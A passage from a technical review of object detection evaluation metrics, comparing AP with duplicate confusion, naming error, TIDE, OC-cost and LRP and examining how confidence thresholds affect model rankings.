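| B | 0.3 | (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.3) / 0.3 = 1.5 |
| C | 0.6 | (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.6 |

The average of the three contributions is 0.8. B contributes the most although it has the lowest confidence. Jena and colleagues divide by s(i) to get this effect, because a few confident predictions would otherwise outweigh many low-confidence ones. For a box with a confidence of 0.9 and a single copy of it at 0.05, duplicate confusion is 0.45 with the division and 0.02 without it.

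The published figure is an average over several IoU and confidence thresholds. In the example, a confidence threshold of 0.5 removes B, the only connection between A and C, so duplicate confusion falls to 0. It also falls to 0 at an IoU threshold of 0.6, because no two boxes overlap that much.

The calculation doesn't use the ground truth, so someone could measure duplicate confusion on their own photographs without labelling them. But without the ground truth, the measure can't distinguish two boxes on one apple from correct boxes on two apples that overlap heavily. A model that predicts nothing gets a perfect score of 0, and Jena and colleagues warn that duplicate confusion is not a good measure by itself. They say it reflects a network's confidence in its own counting, not the accuracy of the count.

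Duplicate confusion is also hard to interpret because it is not a percentage and has no upper limit. For example, eleven identical boxes, each with a confidence of 1, give a score of 10.

### Naming error

Naming error does use the annotations. The evaluator hides all the labels and assigns each prediction to the object it overlaps most, provided the IoU is at least 0.5. It then reveals the labels and counts the mismatches:

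naming error = predictions whose label differs from that of their assigned object / number of objects

The earlier example of the dog, the cat and the sheep shows how this differs from AP. The model first outlined each animal once and labelled the sheep "cat", so one of its three labels was wrong and naming error was 1/3, or 0.33. It then reported each animal under the other two labels as well. Each animal now had one correct label and two wrong ones, which raised naming error to 6/3, or 2, while mean AP improved from 0.67 to 0.78.

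Duplicate confusion compares only predictions of the same class. The hedged output has just one outline per class for each animal, so its duplicate confusion would be 0 if the animals don't overlap. Jena and colleagues therefore need two measures.

Naming error mixes hedging with ordinary misclassification. The first output contained no hedging, but it scored 0.33 because the model labelled a sheep as a cat. A model that gives every object a single wrong label has a naming error of 1, and so does a model that gives every object the right label and one wrong alternative. Most users would prefer the second model, especially if the wrong alternative has low confidence, but naming error gives a wrong label with confidence 0.05 the same weight as one with confidence 0.95.

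### Semantic Sorting and Semantic NMS

Jena and colleagues also propose using semantic segmentation to remove the surplus predictions. Semantic segmentation labels every pixel in an image with a class but doesn't separate objects, so two touching apples form a single "apple" region. A separate network can produce these labels, or the detector can learn to produce them alongside its outlines.

The first step, Semantic Sorting, gives each prediction a new score based on how well it agrees with the map:

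new score = confidence + share of the outline's pixels that the map assigns to the same class + (1 − IoU of the outline with that class's whole region)

The second term favours outlines that stay within the right region, and the third favours outlines that cover only a small part of that region, which protects small objects in a crowd.

The second step, Semantic NMS, works down the new ranking and checks what share of each outline still lies on pixels of its class. If the share reaches a set threshold, the method keeps the prediction and erases its pixels from the map. Otherwise it deletes the prediction. A later duplicate of the same object then covers few remaining pixels of its class.

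Suppose an image shows two apples of 100 pixels each, and the map marks both correctly. A model makes four predictions, each covering 100 pixels. One is a copy of the first apple's outline, shifted so that 20 of its pixels lie on the background. Another labels the first apple "orange".

| Prediction | Confidence | New score | Share of pixels still on the map | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First apple | 0.9 | 2.40 | 100% | kept |
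| Shifted copy | 0.3 | 1.74 | 0% | deleted |
| Second apple | 0.2 | 1.70 | 100% | kept |
| First apple, as "orange" | 0.4 | 1.40 | 0% | deleted |

Standard NMS would delete the shifted copy but keep the "orange" label. A confidence threshold of 0.25 would do worse, since it would keep both errors and delete the second apple.

Semantic NMS depends on a second prediction of what is in the image, the semantic map, which ordinary suppression doesn't use. If the semantic network wrongly labelled the first apple as an orange, the method would delete the correct label and keep the wrong one.

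It is also faster than comparing every pair of masks, because it checks each prediction against the map only once. Jena and colleagues measured an average time of 0.028 seconds, compared with 0.169 seconds for standard NMS on masks.

### Counting nails

Jena and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic images in which duplicate predictions were the main possible error. Each image contains ten identical nails, placed at random around the centre, so some partly cover others. The nails are the only class, which rules out category hedging.

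They compared SOLOv2 with a version that uses Semantic Sorting and Semantic NMS, and also tried both models with CoordConv, which tells the network where each pixel is and might help it separate identical nails. AP here uses a single IoU threshold of 0.50.

| Model | CoordConv | AP | F1 | LRP error | Localisation part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLOv2 | no | 96.87 | 0.47 | 79.65 | 16.55 |
| SOLOv2 | yes | 96.90 | 0.46 | 79.87 | 16.06 |
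| With Semantic Sorting and NMS | no | 98.01 | 0.99 | 33.46 | 15.87 |
| With Semantic Sorting and NMS | yes | 98.01 | 0.99 | 33.37 | 15.75 |

SOLOv2 must have found nearly all the nails to reach its near-perfect AP of 96.9. With recall that high, an F1 of 0.47 means that fewer than a third of its outlines were correct. The LRP error gives the same estimate of about 33 outlines for every ten nails. The new suppression removed almost all the surplus outlines, and the rest fitted the nails about as well as before. CoordConv made hardly any difference.

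AP improved by 1.1 points, probably because some of the false positives had ranked above correct outlines from other images, as in the earlier example of the distant car. But that is a small gain for removing more than 20 false outlines per image, and a researcher who looked only at AP might think the two models were nearly equal.

Nails are an extreme case. Jena and colleagues explain that SOLOv2 relies heavily on appearance to separate objects, which can't work when every object looks the same.

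### Results on COCO

Jena and colleagues compared the new suppression method, Semantic NMS, with Matrix NMS and standard NMS on COCO-minitrain, a smaller sample of the COCO photographs. Compared with both, Semantic NMS reduced duplicate confusion by at least 86.8% and raised F1 by at least 15.4%, but it slightly lowered AP. The paper describes this loss as generally acceptable to an end user because it comes from the tail of the precision-recall curve.

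They then trained on the full COCO dataset and compared their model with several established ones. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 are a smaller and a larger version of the network that extracts features from the image.

| Model | Network | AP | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOLOv2 | ResNet-50 | 37.6 | 20.8 |
| Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 37.2 | 38.4 |
| QueryInst | ResNet-101 | 41.0 | 19.9 |
| SOLOv2 with Semantic Sorting and NMS | ResNet-101 | 37.4 | 45.9 |

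Among the ResNet-101 models, QueryInst has the highest AP and the lowest F1, while Jena and colleagues' model has the lowest AP and the highest F1. If QueryInst found every object, its F1 of 19.9 would mean that about one in nine of its predicted outlines was correct. It also has the worst LRP error and naming error in this group.

Compared with SOLOv2, Semantic Sorting and Semantic NMS reduced duplicate confusion by a factor of up to 33 and LRP error by up to 10 points. The false-positive part of LRP fell by up to 19 points. The measured quality of the remaining masks hardly changed.

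These scores cover everything the models return, without a further confidence threshold, and a threshold might narrow the differences considerably.

### Does the comparison show who hedges?

Jena and colleagues designed the suppression method, Semantic NMS, and two of the measures used to judge it, duplicate confusion and naming error. Semantic NMS deletes same-class copies and labels that disagree with the semantic map. The two measures count these same errors, so large improvements on both are to be expected. F1 and LRP also improved, and they are better evidence because other researchers devised them.

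The comparison is also uneven because only Jena and colleagues' model has a semantic map to check its predictions against. They describe Semantic NMS as a module that others can add to existing systems, but on COCO they built it only on SOLOv2. Adding it to QueryInst would have shown whether the model with the highest AP could keep most of its lead with fewer duplicates.

The drop in AP isn't always small. With ResNet-50, it reached 2.9 points, more than twice the gain that Dave and colleagues compared to a typical new method's. Deleting false positives can't lower AP, so the method must have deleted some correct outlines, which users might want to keep, or ranked them lower.

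The two new measures give conflicting results about which models hedge. QueryInst has the worst naming error but low duplicate confusion. Jena and colleagues conclude that it is prone to both spatial and category hedging, citing F1, LRP, the false-positive part of LRP and naming error. None of these isolates spatial duplicates. Duplicate confusion does, and QueryInst's low score suggests that it is not prone to spatial hedging.

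QueryInst's design may explain the result. It reports several classes for each mask, so its surplus predictions have different labels, and duplicate confusion ignores overlaps between classes. Predictions that overlap no others also lower the average, because the formula divides by the total number of predictions.

Mask R-CNN shows the reverse pattern. Jena and colleagues describe its spatial hedging as relatively low, which they attribute to standard NMS, but its duplicate confusion on COCO is high. Its confidence scale may be one reason. Halving every confidence score halves duplicate confusion for the same predictions but leaves AP unchanged, so a model with higher confidence scores looks worse on duplicate confusion than one with the same duplicates and lower scores.

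The two measures give different results for QueryInst without contradicting each other, because a model can repeat labels without repeating outlines. But this means that neither can be used as a measure of hedging in general. The Mask R-CNN result is more worrying because it suggests that duplicate confusion can differ between models for reasons other than the number of duplicates.

### TIDE and the price of a duplicate

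An older toolbox already includes duplicates in a wider breakdown of errors. Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, divide everything that keeps a detector from a perfect AP into six types:

| Error | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Classification | placed a box well on an object but gave it the wrong label |
| Localisation | gave the right label but placed the box badly |
| Both | gave the wrong label and placed the box badly |
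| Duplicate | placed a correct box on an object that a higher-scoring box had already matched |
| Background | drew a box where there was no object |
| Missed | failed to find an object, in a way that the first two types don't already cover |

A well-placed box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the object, and a badly placed one has an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5. A box with an IoU below 0.1 counts as background.

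The toolbox corrects all the errors of one type, recalculates AP and reports the increase. For example, it moves badly placed boxes onto their objects, or deletes duplicates. It then restores the original output before correcting the next type. It uses this method instead of counting errors because a confident mistake lowers AP more than a doubtful one.

This last step avoids a flaw that Bolya and colleagues found in COCO's own analysis software, which keeps each correction in place when it makes the next. This makes the errors corrected last seem more important than they are. When they swapped the order of two corrections, the apparent effect of background errors fell sharply.

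In their results for Mask R-CNN's boxes on COCO, correcting duplicates would add far less AP than correcting the other errors. The top row gives AP before any correction, and each row below it gives the points that correcting one type of error would add.

| | IoU threshold 0.5 | IoU threshold 0.7 | IoU threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP before correction | 61.7 | 49.7 | 12.0 |
| Localisation | 6.2 | 18.1 | 55.1 |
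| Missed | 7.0 | 7.0 | 4.9 |
| Background | 4.1 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Classification | 3.3 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Both | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Duplicate | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Deleting every false positive at the 0.5 threshold would raise AP by 16.6 points, but deleting only the duplicates would raise it by 0.2. A developer who used this table to plan improvements would not try to reduce duplicates.

This is partly because of how duplicates are defined. A second box counts as a duplicate only if it fits the object well enough to have matched it on its own. A looser copy counts as a localisation error, even if the model has already found the object. As the IoU threshold rises, fewer copies qualify as duplicates, and at 0.6 their measured effect on the score already rounds to zero. Many of the shifted copies that make up spatial hedging would therefore be counted as localisation errors.

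The weighting matters more, because TIDE measures an error by its effect on AP and so gives no weight to errors that don't lower AP. In the earlier example of the distant car, ten duplicates with a confidence of 0.20 lowered AP from 1 to 0.95, so TIDE would report a duplicate error of 5 points. With a confidence of 0.05, they left AP at 1, so TIDE would report an error of zero. In both cases, someone counting objects from the whole list would get twenty instead of ten.

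Category hedging can even make a model look better. The model that labelled a sheep "cat" had a mean AP of 0.67. Correcting that label would raise the score to 1, so its classification error is 33 points. After the model adds six more labels, its mean AP is 0.78, and correcting or deleting all the wrong labels would again raise it to 1. Classification error has fallen to 22 points, although the model now has six wrong labels instead of one. Naming error, which counts the wrong labels, rises from 0.33 to 2.

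Bolya and colleagues write that many detectors, including FCOS and RetinaNet, produce a long tail of low-scoring predictions to boost AP, since COCO accepts 100 per image. These tails made it harder for them to measure how much missed objects lower AP. One way to measure this is to add the missing prediction and see how much AP rises, but the new prediction needs a confidence score. If it gets the lowest score in the list, it ranks below the whole tail and barely raises AP, so detectors with long tails seem to lose very little from the objects they miss. Bolya and colleagues also tried average and randomly chosen scores, with similar results, and finally removed missed objects from the total number of objects instead.

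TIDE detects duplicates that rank high enough to matter, but not those at the bottom of the ranking. FCOS had the largest duplicate error of the detectors in the study, which Bolya and colleagues trace to its NMS overlap threshold of 0.6 instead of the usual 0.5. More recently, *Bridging Object Detection and Segmentation with Polygon Detection Transformers* (2026) used TIDE to compare PolarNeXt, which applies NMS, with two models descended from DETR, which don't. PolarNeXt had almost no duplicate error, and the other two had slightly more. TIDE is a better test of whether such models need NMS than the change in overall AP that Carion and colleagues relied on for DETR, because TIDE's correction removes only false positives, while NMS can also delete correct boxes.

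The breakdown is also useful for other questions. Bolya and colleagues examined a technique that adjusts a mask's confidence according to how well the mask is likely to fit. The technique raised Mask R-CNN's AP by only 0.2 points at an IoU threshold of 0.5. TIDE showed that localisation error had fallen by 1.5 points while classification and background errors had grown, which the overall score did not show.

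Other researchers have criticised TIDE for reasons unrelated to hedging. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) argues that it describes errors without explaining how they arise inside the detector. For instance, many of the errors TIDE labels as localisation are classification failures in which the detector had a better box but didn't choose it. *Differences in Detection* (2026) objects that neither mean AP nor TIDE can compare two models prediction by prediction, so two detectors could have the same duplicate error even if they duplicate detections of entirely different objects.

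### Counting duplicates instead of weighting them

TIDE's error categories can be used without its weighting. In *Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models for Surgical Tool Detection*, Poudel, Simon and Linte (2026) counted the errors of each type because AP can't be computed for the three vision-language models they tested, which give no confidence scores. They compared these models with the detector Grounding DINO on 1,125 frames from videos of robotic prostate surgery. The frames show 2,861 instruments.

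After training on similar frames, Grounding DINO made 500 wrong predictions above a confidence threshold of 0.28, and 79 of them, nearly one in six, were duplicates. The vision-language models made none. Grounding DINO had made only 2 duplicates before the extra training, and all its other types of error became less common after it. Some of this increase may come from the definitions, since a second box counts as a duplicate only if the model names and places it correctly.

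A duplicate count of zero can also be misleading. Before the extra training, the vision-language model LLaVA listed all seven types of instrument for every frame, whichever ones were present. In one published example, it gave the same box all seven labels. This resembles category hedging, but LLaVA's duplicate count stayed at zero because a duplicate must have the correct label. Most of its boxes were also badly placed, and 4,220 were classified as having both the wrong label and a poor position. Naming error would have missed these too, because it ignores predictions with an IoU below 0.5.

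*From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) uses the categories without weights. It labels each box that remains after NMS as correct or as one of five kinds of error, including duplicates, whatever the box's effect on AP. It then tries to estimate the probability of an error from the detector's internal activity.

Researchers have taken up Jena and colleagues' criticism of AP more readily than their measures. Le Jeune (2023), in *Object Detection in Aerial Images in Scarce Data Regimes*, a doctoral thesis done partly at a company that makes airborne cameras, describes duplicate confusion and naming error. Le Jeune calls duplicates "mostly burdensome from an application viewpoint" but still bases most of the analysis on mean AP because it is the most widely used metric.

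Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *SortedAP*, also cite the neglect of low-confidence duplicates as an important deficiency. They respond with another single score, designed so that any additional error lowers it. Their metric ignores confidence and starts from a simple ratio:

TP / (TP + FP + FN)

The evaluator calculates this ratio across the full range of IoU thresholds and takes the area under the resulting curve. For SOLOv2's nails, the ratio at a threshold of 0.5 would be about 10/33, or 0.30, so the duplicates would clearly lower the score. But the score would be the same if the 23 extra outlines were on the background, so a developer still would not know what to fix.

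*Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), a paper on segmenting crowded scenes, uses a simpler direct measure called the mask redundancy rate. It is the share of a model's masks that standard NMS would delete at an IoU threshold of 0.5. For the three apple boxes, NMS would keep A and C and delete B, which gives a rate of one third. This is easier to interpret than a duplicate confusion of 0.8, and it doesn't change if a model halves all its confidence scores. Like duplicate confusion, it needs no annotations and can count different objects that overlap as duplicates, a weakness of NMS that the paper points out.

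The paper used the measure to test whether training could replace filtering out duplicates afterwards. The original Falcon Perception model removes duplicates by first discarding predictions whose centres are too close to an earlier one's, then applying NMS to the masks. The new version was trained with reinforcement learning that counted every duplicate as a false positive and lowered the reward. With both steps, 5.7% of the original model's masks were redundant, compared with 0.7% of the new version's. Without the check on centres, the rates were 39.2% and 2.1%.

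## Whether setting a threshold removes the problem

Falcon Perception's developers trained it to avoid duplicates, which is worth the effort only if a simpler filter would not remove them. Jena and colleagues found many surplus predictions on COCO, but they scored everything the models returned. A defender of average precision (AP) can reply that nobody would use that output without first setting a confidence threshold. If the threshold removes the surplus, it matters little which model produced more of it. But if the surplus remains, or the threshold also removes too many correct predictions, AP has failed to measure a real difference between models.

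### The cost of correcting an image

Otani and colleagues designed their metric, optimal correction cost (OC-cost), to measure the cheapest way of turning a model's predictions for one image into the ground truth. Pairing a prediction with an object has a cost between 0 and 1:

cost of a pair = λ × position cost + (1 − λ) × label cost

position cost = (1 − GIoU) / 2

label cost = (1 − confidence) / 2 if the label is right, or (1 + confidence) / 2 if it is wrong

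GIoU is a version of IoU that equals 1 for identical boxes and falls towards −1 as two separate boxes move apart. The setting λ determines how much position matters compared with the label.

A model rarely makes exactly as many predictions as there are objects. The metric therefore adds a dummy object to match with surplus predictions and a dummy prediction to match with missed objects. Each match with a dummy has a fixed cost, β. The metric finds the set of matches with the lowest total cost, and OC-cost is their average cost. A benchmark's score is the average over its images, so an image of one dog counts as much as an image of a crowd.

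Suppose an image shows two apples, and a model outlines both perfectly with a confidence of 0.9. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.6, the settings that Otani and colleagues prefer, each pair of prediction and apple costs 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. If the model adds a duplicate with a confidence of 0.05, the duplicate is matched to the dummy object at a cost of 0.6, and OC-cost rises to (0.025 + 0.025 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.217.

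| Duplicates added | AP, if they rank last | OC-cost (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.217 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.485 |
| 98 | 1 | 0.589 |

OC-cost gives a duplicate a penalty of 0.6 whether its confidence is 0.05 or 0.95, unless a threshold has already removed it. The score therefore depends heavily on how the predictions are filtered beforehand. Without a filter, a long list of predictions pushes the score towards 0.6, however good the best boxes are.

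OC-cost also depends on the confidence of correct boxes. If the model in the example had found both apples with a confidence of 0.45 instead of 0.9, each pair would have had a cost of 0.14. A model with low confidence scores therefore gets a worse OC-cost than one that draws the same boxes with higher scores, even if both have a suitable threshold.

### Which output people preferred

To test whether OC-cost matches human judgement, Otani and colleagues showed three annotators the output of two detectors, RetinaNet and YOLOF, on 1,057 COCO images and asked which looked better. They kept the answers of the two annotators who agreed most. Even this pair disagreed on 285 images, which the researchers dropped, leaving 772. The pair's Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46.

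| Metric | Share of the 772 images where it agreed with the annotators |
|---|---|
| OC-cost, λ = 0.5, β = 0.6 | 0.806 |
| OC-cost, λ = 0.2, β = 0.6 | 0.795 |
| mean AP for the single image | 0.696 |
| OC-cost, λ = 0.5, β = 0.3 | 0.58 |

At its best settings, OC-cost agreed with the annotators on about 85 more images than mean AP (mAP) did. But Otani and colleagues found those settings by trying a grid of values on the same judgements, so its score of 0.806 is probably a little too high. With β at 0.3, OC-cost did worse than mAP. Otani and colleagues had also picked images on which OC-cost's preference changed with its settings, so the choice of settings probably matters more here than it would on ordinary images.

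The comparison computes mAP on one image at a time, whereas benchmarks pool all the images. It also doesn't test whether a threshold would have changed the annotators' preferences. An annotator who preferred YOLOF's picture because RetinaNet's had more stray boxes might choose RetinaNet's once both had been filtered.

### Five detectors, filtered in two ways

A separate experiment comes closer to testing the effect of filtering. Otani and colleagues ran five detectors on COCO's validation images and tuned their non-maximum suppression (NMS) settings twice, once for mAP and once for OC-cost.

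| Detector | mAP (tuned for mAP) | OC-cost (tuned for mAP) | mAP (tuned for OC-cost) | OC-cost (tuned for OC-cost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VFNet | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| DETR | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| YOLOF | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| RetinaNet | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

In the last two columns, the metrics rank the detectors in almost opposite orders. DETR and Faster R-CNN have the highest mAP and the worst OC-cost. Otani and colleagues conclude that the metrics measure different things and caution that the disagreement doesn't make either one wrong.

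But DETR and Faster R-CNN are also the two detectors whose scores are the same under both kinds of tuning. DETR has no NMS to adjust, so the researchers left its output unfiltered. Faster R-CNN had settings to adjust, but its published scores don't change. The other three improved greatly on OC-cost, and the two metrics give compatible rankings of them. VFNet leads on both, while YOLOF and RetinaNet tie on mAP and differ by only 0.02 on OC-cost. The near-reversal therefore comes from comparing three detectors with cleaner output against two whose output had not changed.

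The length of DETR's list can explain almost all of its score. In an image with seven objects and 100 predictions, at least 93 predictions must be assigned to the dummy object. Even if the other seven were perfect and fully confident, OC-cost would be 93 × 0.6 / 100 = 0.56, and DETR scored 0.57. A confidence threshold would have shortened the list without NMS, as Carion and colleagues showed when they dropped DETR's detections below 85% confidence for panoptic segmentation.

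VFNet is the best of the five detectors on each metric when tuned for that metric. Retuning it cut its OC-cost from 0.54 to 0.26 and brought the number of boxes per image close to the true average of 7.2. That drop of 0.28 is seven times the gap between VFNet and YOLOF after tuning, so the choice of filter mattered far more here than the choice among those three detectors.

The filter lowered VFNet's mAP from 0.44 to 0.37, so some of the deleted boxes must have been correct. Their loss might matter to a user, or the user might never have noticed them among so many wrong ones. Comparing the two scores doesn't show which is the case.

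Otani and colleagues also drew 100 random samples, each containing 30% of the validation images, and found that OC-cost ranked the detectors more consistently than mAP did. That consistency is an advantage for a small benchmark, but it doesn't make the comparison with DETR fairer, because a detector that returns 100 boxes for every image will do badly on OC-cost in any sample.

### Segmentation models at their best thresholds

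The same question applies to the LRP errors in the COCO comparison by Jena and colleagues, which range from 83 to 97 out of 100. The false-positive part ranges from 71 to 95, so on average over classes only 5 to 29% of the predictions were correct. Any threshold that removed mostly wrong predictions would lower these errors, so the scores measure the unfiltered lists, not what the models can do with a suitable threshold.

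Oksuz and colleagues published optimal LRP (the lowest error across all thresholds) for two of the same designs, Mask R-CNN and its extension Hybrid Task Cascade (HTC).

| Model and source | AP | LRP error | False-positive part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN, whole output (Jena and colleagues) | 38.6 | 86.6 | 77.5 |
| HTC, whole output (Jena and colleagues) | 39.6 | 95.5 | 92.7 |
| Mask R-CNN, best thresholds (Oksuz and colleagues) | 38.4 | 67.8 | 24.9 |
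| HTC, best thresholds (Oksuz and colleagues) | 43.8 | 63.6 | 23.4 |

HTC has a higher AP than Mask R-CNN in both papers. Its LRP error is 8.9 points higher when every prediction counts, but 4.2 points lower when each class has its best threshold. The sizes of these gaps aren't comparable, because the papers used different networks to extract image features, and HTC had trained for longer than Mask R-CNN in the second comparison. Still, HTC's long tail of false positives evidently doesn't stop it from giving better output once the thresholds are set.

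The same agreement extends to the ten instance segmentation models that Oksuz and colleagues list, where AP and optimal LRP contradict each other only about PointRend. PointRend has an AP of 36.3, but its optimal LRP is 0.2 points worse than that of two models with lower APs, 35.8 and 36.0. The list does not include SOLOv2 or QueryInst, which had some of the lowest F1 scores in the comparison by Jena and colleagues.

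Even when setting a threshold doesn't change which detector ranks higher, it can shrink the gap between them. Oksuz and colleagues compared two versions of Faster R-CNN on Open Images, a large photograph dataset, using 200 and 30 candidate regions per image. The larger number raised AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 from 32.6 to 39.2 but improved optimal LRP, an error measure, only from 79.9 to 79.2. At each version's best confidence threshold, the one with 200 candidates had 5.7 points higher recall but 5.7 points lower precision, so the loss in precision nearly offset the gain in recall.

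Optimal LRP chooses thresholds on the test images themselves, so it reports the best LRP score that thresholding could achieve on them. Even at those thresholds, the Mask R-CNN model in the table missed 43.5% of the objects, on average over classes. Finding more of them would require lowering the thresholds and accepting some of the false positives again.

### What a high AP guarantees

The orchard study by Asad and colleagues used one low threshold, 0.05, for all six detectors. YOLO11n had the highest AP on both the strict and the lenient version, but YOLOv10n had a higher F1, at 0.78 against 0.75. YOLO11n found 20 more apples than YOLOv10n but produced 175 more false positives. RT-DETR-L was close behind YOLO11n on AP, but it produced 5,061 false positives and had an F1 of only 0.36.

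The study doesn't give the best F1 for each model, but its AP figures are high enough to set a minimum. Suppose no confidence threshold gives a detector an F1 above some value F. Rearranging the formula for F1 then limits precision at every level of recall r above F/2:

precision ≤ F × r / (2r − F)

Precision can't exceed 1 either. The area under these two limits is the highest AP the detector could have. For F = 0.83, the area is 0.948. RT-DETR-L's AP at an IoU of 0.5 was 0.951, so at least one threshold must give it an F1 above 0.83. The same calculation for the other detectors gives these minimums:

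| Detector | AP at IoU 0.5 | F1 at threshold 0.05 | Best F1 is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11n | 0.962 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| RT-DETR-L | 0.951 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| YOLOv10n | 0.950 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.909 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| FCOS | 0.899 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| SSDLite320 | 0.540 | 0.08 | 0.42 |

The threshold therefore caused RT-DETR-L's very low F1. With a better threshold, it would beat the score that put YOLOv10n first. The smaller reversal between YOLO11n and YOLOv10n is unresolved, because both could score higher at a threshold other than 0.05 and the minimums don't show which would then rank higher.

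*Detection of Endangered Deer Species Using UAV Imagery* (2025) offers a rough check, since it compares the same two families of detector on drone photographs. It sets a separate threshold for each model (0.255 for RT-DETR-L, 0.174 for a YOLO11 detector and 0.164 for a YOLO11 segmentation model). With these thresholds, RT-DETR-L performed about as well as the segmentation model. The paper shows no gap close in size to the orchard study's, which was between 0.36 and 0.78, though the two studies used different images and training.

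The calculation also changes how to read the nail experiment by Jena and colleagues. SOLOv2's F1 was 0.47, but its AP of 0.969 guarantees an F1 of at least 0.87 at some threshold. At that threshold there would be no more than about three errors per ten nails, missed nails and surplus outlines combined. Most of the duplicates must therefore rank below most of the correct outlines, where a threshold can remove them. Semantic NMS reached an F1 of 0.99, so it may still have an advantage, but a much smaller one than the published comparison suggests.

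The guarantee is much weaker on COCO, where many detectors have an AP of about 0.6 at an IoU of 0.5. For a single class, an AP of 0.6 is compatible with a best F1 anywhere from 0.47 to 0.77. Two detectors with the same AP could therefore have very different F1 scores at their best thresholds, and the only way to find out is to measure them.

### Thresholds that don't fit every object

A user normally sets one threshold for all classes, which can make even a well-tuned detector look worse. Oksuz and colleagues found that the best threshold varied widely between classes, especially for RetinaNet. For ATSS, a threshold above 0.75 removed every correct detection in the classes they examined. They also tested a video detector that links boxes from frame to frame and accepts only boxes above a threshold. Setting that threshold separately for each class raised AP at an IoU of 0.5 by up to about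 9 points compared with using one threshold for all classes.

Confidence also depends on an object's size. Soon and Hsieh (2026), in *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture*, studied detectors that take text prompts. On COCO, Grounding DINO gave small objects an average confidence of 0.18 and large ones 0.52, even with the same form of prompt. They attribute this gap partly to small regions having fewer pixels to average, which makes their match with the text noisier.

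| Object size | Threshold that finds 30% | Threshold that finds 50% | Threshold that finds 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.186 | 0.129 | 0.088 |
| Medium | 0.302 | 0.234 | 0.184 |
| Large | 0.645 | 0.476 | 0.350 |

At a threshold of 0.476, the detector finds half of the large objects but far fewer than 30% of the small ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.129 finds half of the small objects but produces many more false positives on large ones. Choosing the best threshold for each size raised F1 by 0.102 for large objects but by only 0.001 for small ones. Soon and Hsieh conclude that thresholds alone can't solve the problem for small objects, because their correct and incorrect boxes have similar scores. That is plausible, but a gain near zero could also mean that the shared threshold already suited small objects.

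They also tried raising the scores of small objects without retraining. In 79 cases where an image contained both small and large objects of the same category, the model's ten most confident predictions included 41.5% of the small objects present, up from 34.7%. But AP for the combined ranking fell from 0.500 to 0.476, because the change also moved false positives up the list.

A threshold chosen in some conditions may not work in others. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, kept one YOLOv8 model fixed and looked for thresholds at which it would miss no more than 20% of the objects in a road scene. With a threshold set on clear days, the model missed 28 to 36% at night. New thresholds for night scenes brought the misses back within the limit, but with 43 to 117 false positives per image. A driver-assistance system that needs this recall can't discard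 its low-confidence predictions, so the number of errors among them matters. Taylor and colleagues don't separate duplicates from other false positives, and some of these false positives may be easy to remove with stricter NMS.

The right threshold can even differ between two copies of the same design. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2022) trained four designs 11 times each, changing only the random starting values of some layers. For each of the 44 detectors, they found the highest threshold at which it missed as few nearby pedestrians as possible. This threshold and the resulting number of false alarms both varied greatly between runs of the same design. Seven detectors missed a nearby pedestrian even at a threshold of 0.01.

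The field's usual score averages the miss rate over nine preset levels of false alarms. In this study, the design called FPN-ResNet-50 did worst on that score, averaging 11.6% against 9.1% for the best design. But when thresholds were chosen separately for each detector, one of its runs had the fewest false alarms at the threshold for nearby pedestrians, at 0.48 per image.

The result is fragile because the hardest few of 348 nearby pedestrians determine each threshold. It also isn't evidence about duplicates, because Feifel and colleagues counted only false alarms unrelated to any pedestrian. They left duplicates out because they regard several boxes on one person as less disruptive to a car than a box on an empty road.

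### The reversals that remain

Setting a suitable threshold for each model removes most of the dramatic reversals or leaves them without support. RT-DETR-L's low F1 in the orchard comes from the threshold, HTC overtakes Mask R-CNN at the best thresholds, and DETR's OC-cost mostly reflects the number of boxes it returned.

The remaining reversals on COCO are small. Of the 22 object detectors that Oksuz and colleagues compared, none has an optimal LRP more than 1.1 points worse than that of a detector with the same or lower AP. The largest gap is between ATSS and RetinaNet. Libra R-CNN's AP is 0.2 points higher than FCOS's, but its optimal LRP is 0.7 points worse. Differences in how well the boxes fit contribute to these gaps, so false positives can't fully explain them.

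A larger reversal remains among detectors that take text prompts. In the SAM 3 comparison, OWLv2 beat LLMDet-L on AP but scored clearly lower on classification-gated F1, even though each model had its own tuned threshold. That F1 score depends heavily on whether a model recognises that an object is absent, so the result is weak evidence about duplicates.

Some duplicates also have high confidence, such as SAM 3's extra outlines around whole groups and Grounding DINO's repeated boxes on surgical instruments. Users would see these faults in the models' output, and a threshold high enough to remove them could also remove correct predictions.

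The published results don't show whether setting a threshold removes the problem for SOLOv2 and QueryInst. An experiment could settle this by testing the models that Jena and colleagues used with a procedure close to that of *RipBench*. Researchers could divide COCO's 5,000 validation images in half, choose each model's confidence thresholds and any suppression settings on one half, and test the models on the other. They would measure F1, LRP error, and the number of duplicates and wrong labels per object, alongside AP for the full list of predictions.

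The researchers would need to compare the models using at least two thresholds, the one with the best F1 and the one at which each model finds the same share of objects, perhaps 60%. Without the second, a model could have few duplicates only because it reports few objects. Thresholds can vary between training runs, so the researchers should train each design several times. They should also report results for small and large objects separately.

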